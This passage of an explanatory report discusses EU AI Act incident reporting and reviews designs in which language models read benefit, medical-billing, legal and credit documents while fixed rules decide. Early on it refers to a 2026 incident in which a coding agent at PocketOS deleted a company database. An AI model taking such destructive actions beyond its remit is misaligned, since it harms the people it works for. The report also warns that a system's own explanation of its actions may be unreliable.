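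Those deadlines are much shorter than the time a proper inquiry takes. The outside investigators arrived on 29 July, sixteen days after the Hugging Face attack ended and one day past a fifteen-day limit counted from then, and they didn't have their fullest set of transcripts until mid-August. Article 73 allows for this by letting the supplier send an incomplete report first and a full one later. The first report can rely on the execution log for what happened, but it should present any explanation of why the system acted as provisional, particularly if the explanation came from the system itself.

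The supplier must then investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This may be the most useful duty in either article for finding out why a system acted, because a counterfactual test needs the unaltered system. OpenAI's decision to encrypt its research model wouldn't necessarily conflict with such a rule, since the model still exists and an authority could ask the company to run it.

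Neither 2026 incident fits these articles well. A general coding agent like the one at PocketOS isn't normally a high-risk system under the Act, however much damage it does. The Act also excludes research and testing on models not yet on the market. That exclusion would help OpenAI with its research model, though less clearly with GPT-5.6 Sol. A separate article requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, but it sets no fixed deadline and gives outside investigators no right to see the transcripts.

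## Benefit claims and medical bills: a language model reads, fixed rules decide

Nobody could establish why the PocketOS agent deleted the database, partly because a language model had made the decision. A company can avoid this problem by giving the model a smaller job, such as drafting rules or reading documents, and leaving the decision to software that follows fixed steps. The record of those steps can be exact, but it still depends on what the model supplied.

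### Drafting rules from the law

*Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) describes a modern engine similar to the British Nationality Act program. A language model reads the law and official guidance and drafts rules, citing the clause behind each one. Experts write test cases that the rules must pass. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all be true together, then applies the rules to each applicant.

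The design is meant for rules with exceptions to their exceptions. One of the test laws, invented for the purpose, covers spacecraft crews. Pilots need 500 flight hours and a licence (A). People aged 60 or over (B) are exempt, but not on orbital missions (C). Anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours (D) is exempt whatever their age. The solver checks whether this formula is true, where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not":

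$$A\lor(B\land\neg C)\lor D$$

A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence qualifies through D alone. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 got this case wrong every time.

The full test had 225 scenarios, covering two British immigration requirements, the spacecraft law and a construction insurance policy. The engine got all 225 right, which follows from its design, because the researchers defined a right answer as one that agreed with the rules the engine was running. They also supplied those rules and the applicants' details ready-made, so the test did not cover drafting rules or reading documents. All three researchers are from Aethis, which develops the engine, and have a commercial interest in the comparison.

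A better test used 949 cases from LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tasks. A language model drafted the rules, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 extracted the facts from each case for the engine.

| Correct answers | Engine, with Sonnet 4.6 reading | Sonnet 4.6 alone | Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three tasks the researchers chose (99 cases) | 96 | 75 | 88 |
| Six tasks picked at random (850 cases) | 804 | 796 | 791 |
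| All nine (949 cases) | 900 | 871 | 879 |

The engine's lead is large only on the three tasks that the researchers chose because they suited the engine. The researchers had also seen all the test cases for those tasks while refining the reading model's instructions. On the random tasks, the engine's lead over both Claude models is small and could be due to chance. Many of these tasks depend on a single condition, so the engine can do little more than repeat the reading model's answer. GPT-5.4 got only 595 of the 949 right, but mostly because of the prompt's format. On one task, its score rose from 54% to 93% when the researchers removed the worked examples.

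This record shows exactly how the system applied the rules to the facts, but the facts, the rules or both may be wrong. A badly drafted rule can harm every applicant it covers, though a reviewer can find it in one place and correct it for everyone.

A solver can also check reasons that an agency has already given. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2025) applies this check to 50 appeal cases from CalFresh, California's food benefit. In one case, the county had stopped a shop worker's benefits because his $728.11 a month in wages and $1,950.30 in unemployment benefit together exceeded the income limit of $2,082. A language model translated the regulations and the county's explanation into logic, and the solver found them consistent. When Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla changed the outcome to "eligible" but kept the explanation, the solver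 reported a contradiction and identified the regulation involved.

They reversed the outcome in all 50 cases, and the solver classified about 98% of the resulting 100 versions correctly. However, a reversed outcome is an easy contradiction to find. The solver also can't check whether the county got the income right. If the county had counted one payment twice, its explanation would still have matched the regulation.

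### Different answers under the same name

In March 2026, GPT-5.4 answered 56 of the 58 insurance scenarios correctly (96.6%). One of its two mistakes was to reject a claim on a project worth exactly £500 million, although the policy covered projects worth £500 million or more. In April, with the same prompt and no announced change of version, it answered all 58 correctly, along with 16 new ones. Simpson and colleagues treat this change as the main argument for their design, because a company that approves a model on its March score can't be sure what it is using in April.

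Two corrected answers don't prove that OpenAI changed anything, because the model's output is partly random. The change in Claude Opus 4.6 is harder to explain by chance. In March it failed all ten attempts at each of seven spacecraft scenarios. In April it failed only one of the 68 spacecraft scenarios. But Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 62 correct to 60.

The cause is uncertain. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that Anthropic documents its model names from Claude 4.6 onwards as referring to fixed versions. A provider can still change what surrounds a fixed model, such as hidden instructions or safety filters. The difference could also come from the test software. Simpson and colleagues had already corrected one result because their software had cut off some answers, and they withdrew another when they could not reproduce it.

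*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence that such changes happen. A program sent the letter "x" to 189 online model services every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities that each service gave for the next word or word fragment. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers looked for large, lasting shifts. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models that anybody can download and run. They found none in the 19 OpenAI services, though the monitoring took place in 2025, before the GPT-5.4 tests.

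A lender has little chance of proving that a provider's model has stayed the same. Abraham and Bucknall looked at nine companies that offer their own models online, and none let outsiders verify that the model being served was the one the company had tested for safety. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. Replicate, a hosting company, already has a better system and identifies each deployed version by a hash of its contents.

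Such changes can't affect stored rules or the solver, as Simpson and colleagues say. But if a model reads the documents, as in the LegalBench test, a change in that model can alter the facts given to the solver, and therefore the decision.

### Medical bills and quoted evidence

Medical billing already has written rules in the form of fee catalogues, but somebody has to read the doctor's notes. Hölter, Geis and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification*, divided the work as follows:

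1. Software finds the catalogue that was valid on the treatment date. It checks that each billing code exists, that the quantities are within the limits and that no two codes exclude each other.
2. A language model reads the notes and judges whether they support each item, contradict it or lack a required detail.
3. If the model finds support or a contradiction, it must quote the notes. Software discards any quotation that doesn't appear there word for word. If none is left, it marks the judgement as incomplete.
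4. Fixed rules combine the results. The software accepts the bill only if every item has support and every catalogue check has passed.

The researchers tested this on 36 invented bills with an invented catalogue modelled on Germany's. For comparison, they gave the same four models the notes, the bill and the whole catalogue in a single request and let them decide.

| Model | Correct, divided work | Correct, model alone | Wrongly accepted, divided work | Wrongly accepted, model alone |
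|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 28 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| MedGemma 27B | 22 | 19 | 5 | 14 |
| Qwen3 14B | 33 | 32 | 0 | 2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 28 | 32 | 1 | 0 |

Dividing the work did not consistently improve accuracy. Two models did better and two did worse, and the best result came from a model working alone. Wrong acceptances fell from 16 to 6 across the models, but nearly all of the drop came from MedGemma. The researchers ran each model only once on each bill, so small differences could be due to chance.

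The clearest benefit came from writing down what the notes had to contain. Fourteen items lacked a required detail. Given the written requirements, the four models identified the omission in 44 of 56 judgements, compared with 29 when the researchers removed the requirements. Both figures come from the design that divides the work between model and rules, so the improvement is due to the written requirements rather than to that division.

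The quotation check overturned 21 judgements, 19 of which had been correct. In one case, according to the notes, the doctor had expressly not carried out an examination that was on the bill. Gemma correctly identified the contradiction but didn't quote the sentence, so the software recorded the bill as impossible to evaluate instead of rejecting it. This kind of error is fairly safe if a person then looks at the bill. The check also accepts irrelevant evidence, even a single matching letter, because it tests only whether the quoted text appears in the notes.

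The catalogue checks, the check that the quotation is present and the step from judgements to outcome are exact. The last step prevents a mistake that Qwen3 14B made on its own. One bill used the code "I1", which wasn't in the catalogue. The model's output stated that no rule applied to the code, but still accepted the whole bill. When fixed rules combine the results, a bill can't be accepted in full if no rule applies to one of its codes.

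### Fraud scores and a checked write-up

Neither of these designs explains a statistical model's score. In *A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences*, Dou and Cao (2026) leave the decision to a statistical model that scores payments for fraud, and a language model writes the explanation. An analyst asks why one payment has a different score from similar ones. Software finds the ten most similar past payments whose scores differ from that payment's by at least 0.2. For each input, it then subtracts their average SHAP value from the payment's own SHAP value.

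The loan applicant's attribution scores were −0.24 for debt and −0.15 for months in her job. Suppose ten similar applicants with higher overall scores had average attribution scores of −0.04 for debt and −0.13 for months in the job. Short tenure lowered her overall score by only 0.02 more than it lowered theirs on average, while debt lowered it by 0.20 more, so debt is the main reason her overall score is lower.

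The language model must attach an evidence number to each claim. A checker then compares the claims with the recorded evidence, and the model gets one chance to correct a rejected draft. In a test on 300 simulated payments, run three times each, all 900 explanations passed. In another 900 runs, the same model received the data and the question but not the procedure. It used SHAP values in 475 of them, chose suitable comparison payments in only 16 and never gave evidence numbers. Nobody had told it to do any of these things, so the experiment mainly shows that the model reliably follows a procedure when given one.

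The procedure can change which factors the explanation identifies. For a payment that scored 0.93, the unguided model chose comparison payments that also scored about 0.93, and identified the amount as the strongest factor. The full procedure chose payments whose scores averaged 0.38, and pointed to the customer's average spending over the previous day and week. The amount had raised the scores of both the payment and its comparison group, so it explained little of the gap between them. As with the baselines for attribution scores, a reader needs to know which comparison group the explanation uses.

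The arithmetic and the links between claims and evidence are exact. In a separate test on three payments, the SHAP values added up to the fraud model's output to within 0.000005. Dou and Cao state that their checker tests consistency with the recorded evidence and not "business correctness". If the data recorded the wrong amount for a payment, an explanation based on that amount could still pass.

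### An exact trace of a wrong refusal

Suppose the lender uses a language model to read credit reports and its rule engine to decide. The applicant earns $4,000 a month and pays $1,520 towards her debts, so her true debt ratio is 0.38. Her credit report also lists a car loan of $280 a month that she has already repaid. The model counts this loan as current and reports a ratio of 0.45.

The engine then applies R1, R2 and R3 to that ratio and her 10 months in the job, and refuses her. Every line of the trace accurately records what the engine did, and a replay will give the same refusal. With the correct ratio of 0.38, which is below R1's limit of 0.43, the engine would not have refused her.

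To catch the mistake, the lender has to keep a record of the reading as well as the trace:

```
Source: credit report, page 2 (copy stored, hash recorded)
Quoted passage: "Car loan, monthly payment $280"
Read by: model version, prompt and settings
Extracted value: car loan, current, $280 a month
Calculated: (1,520 + 280) / 4,000 = 0.45
Sent to rule engine: debt ratio 0.45
```

The reviewer needs the source document, because the quotation alone would support the mistake. The quoted words are in the report, so they would pass a check like the one for medical bills. If she opens the report, she can see that the next line reads "Closed, balance $0". The quotation is still useful because it helps her find the right place in a long file.

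The extracted value shows that the model misread the loan's status and that the arithmetic was correct. It would also be the most useful line for the applicant, who may not know whether 0.45 is right but will know at once that she no longer has a car loan.

The lender needs to know the model version so that it can have the same model read the report several more times and check whether the mistake was a one-off. If the model keeps making the mistake, the lender can look for other customers whose reports that version read.

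*LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses* (Hamotskyi, Gautam and Hänig, 2026) describes a system, tested for Germany's central bank, that already keeps part of this record. The bank must decide whether it can accept bonds as security for loans. For the simpler criteria, a language model records the value as printed, a standardised version and an exact quotation. One printed value is "up to 10.000,00€", which means ten thousand euros in German notation. Software that expects English notation could easily turn it into ten, and a reviewer who has both the printed and standardised values can spot the error.

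Two models reached the right decision on 82% and 84% of the documents. Small reading errors add up because a bond has to meet six criteria. If a model judges each criterion correctly 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all six right only 83% of the time.

The final decision can also be right when an extracted value is wrong. The bank requires the amount of a bond to be fixed, so a model that extracts the wrong fixed amount still gives the right answer on that criterion. If the applicant's true ratio were 0.44, reading it as 0.45 would not affect the refusal. An auditor who checks only the decisions would miss both errors, so she has to compare a sample of extracted values with the documents.

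### When nobody can write the rules

The best argument for these designs is that they make mistakes easier to locate. If the lender's language model had made the whole decision, a reviewer would have to work out whether the error came from misreading the car loan, misapplying the policy or some influence missing from the model's explanation. With the work divided, she can test the rules by entering 0.38 into the rule engine herself, and check the model's reading separately. This helps even when accuracy doesn't improve. *From Large Language Model Predicates to Logic Tensor Networks* (2026), which checks offers to public buyers in a similar way, reports accuracy comparable to other methods and presents interpretability as the main advantage.

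This approach requires rules that someone can write down. The procurement system relied on hand-coded rules for one legal setting. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla acknowledge that formal rules can't fully capture the vague standards, discretion and context-dependent exceptions in welfare law.

The immigration scenarios show that such a system usually takes discretion as an input. An applicant for citizenship can avoid the "life in the UK" test if an official uses discretion to waive it. The engine receives this as a true-or-false field called "discretion applied". It handles the field correctly, but the difficult question is whether the official should have granted the waiver. Somebody has to answer that before the engine starts.

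A language model could fill in a field like that too. Suppose the lender adds a rule to refuse anyone whose income is unstable, and a model decides that a freelance translator's income is unstable. The trace would show that the rule was applied exactly, but the support for the judgement that decided the case would be the model's own explanation. A quotation from her bank statements would prove that her income varied, but not that it varied enough to count as unstable.

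The lender could replace the judgement with a precise rule, such as refusing anyone whose monthly income varied by more than 20% over the past year. The trace would then be easy to check, but the rule might turn away people who could comfortably repay, much as Robodebt's equally precise income averaging produced incorrect debts.

Written rules therefore suit fee limits, income thresholds and other matters that the law or a contract already defines precisely. The lender should record who or what made a judgement about unstable income and which evidence they used, and let a person reconsider the judgement if the applicant objects.
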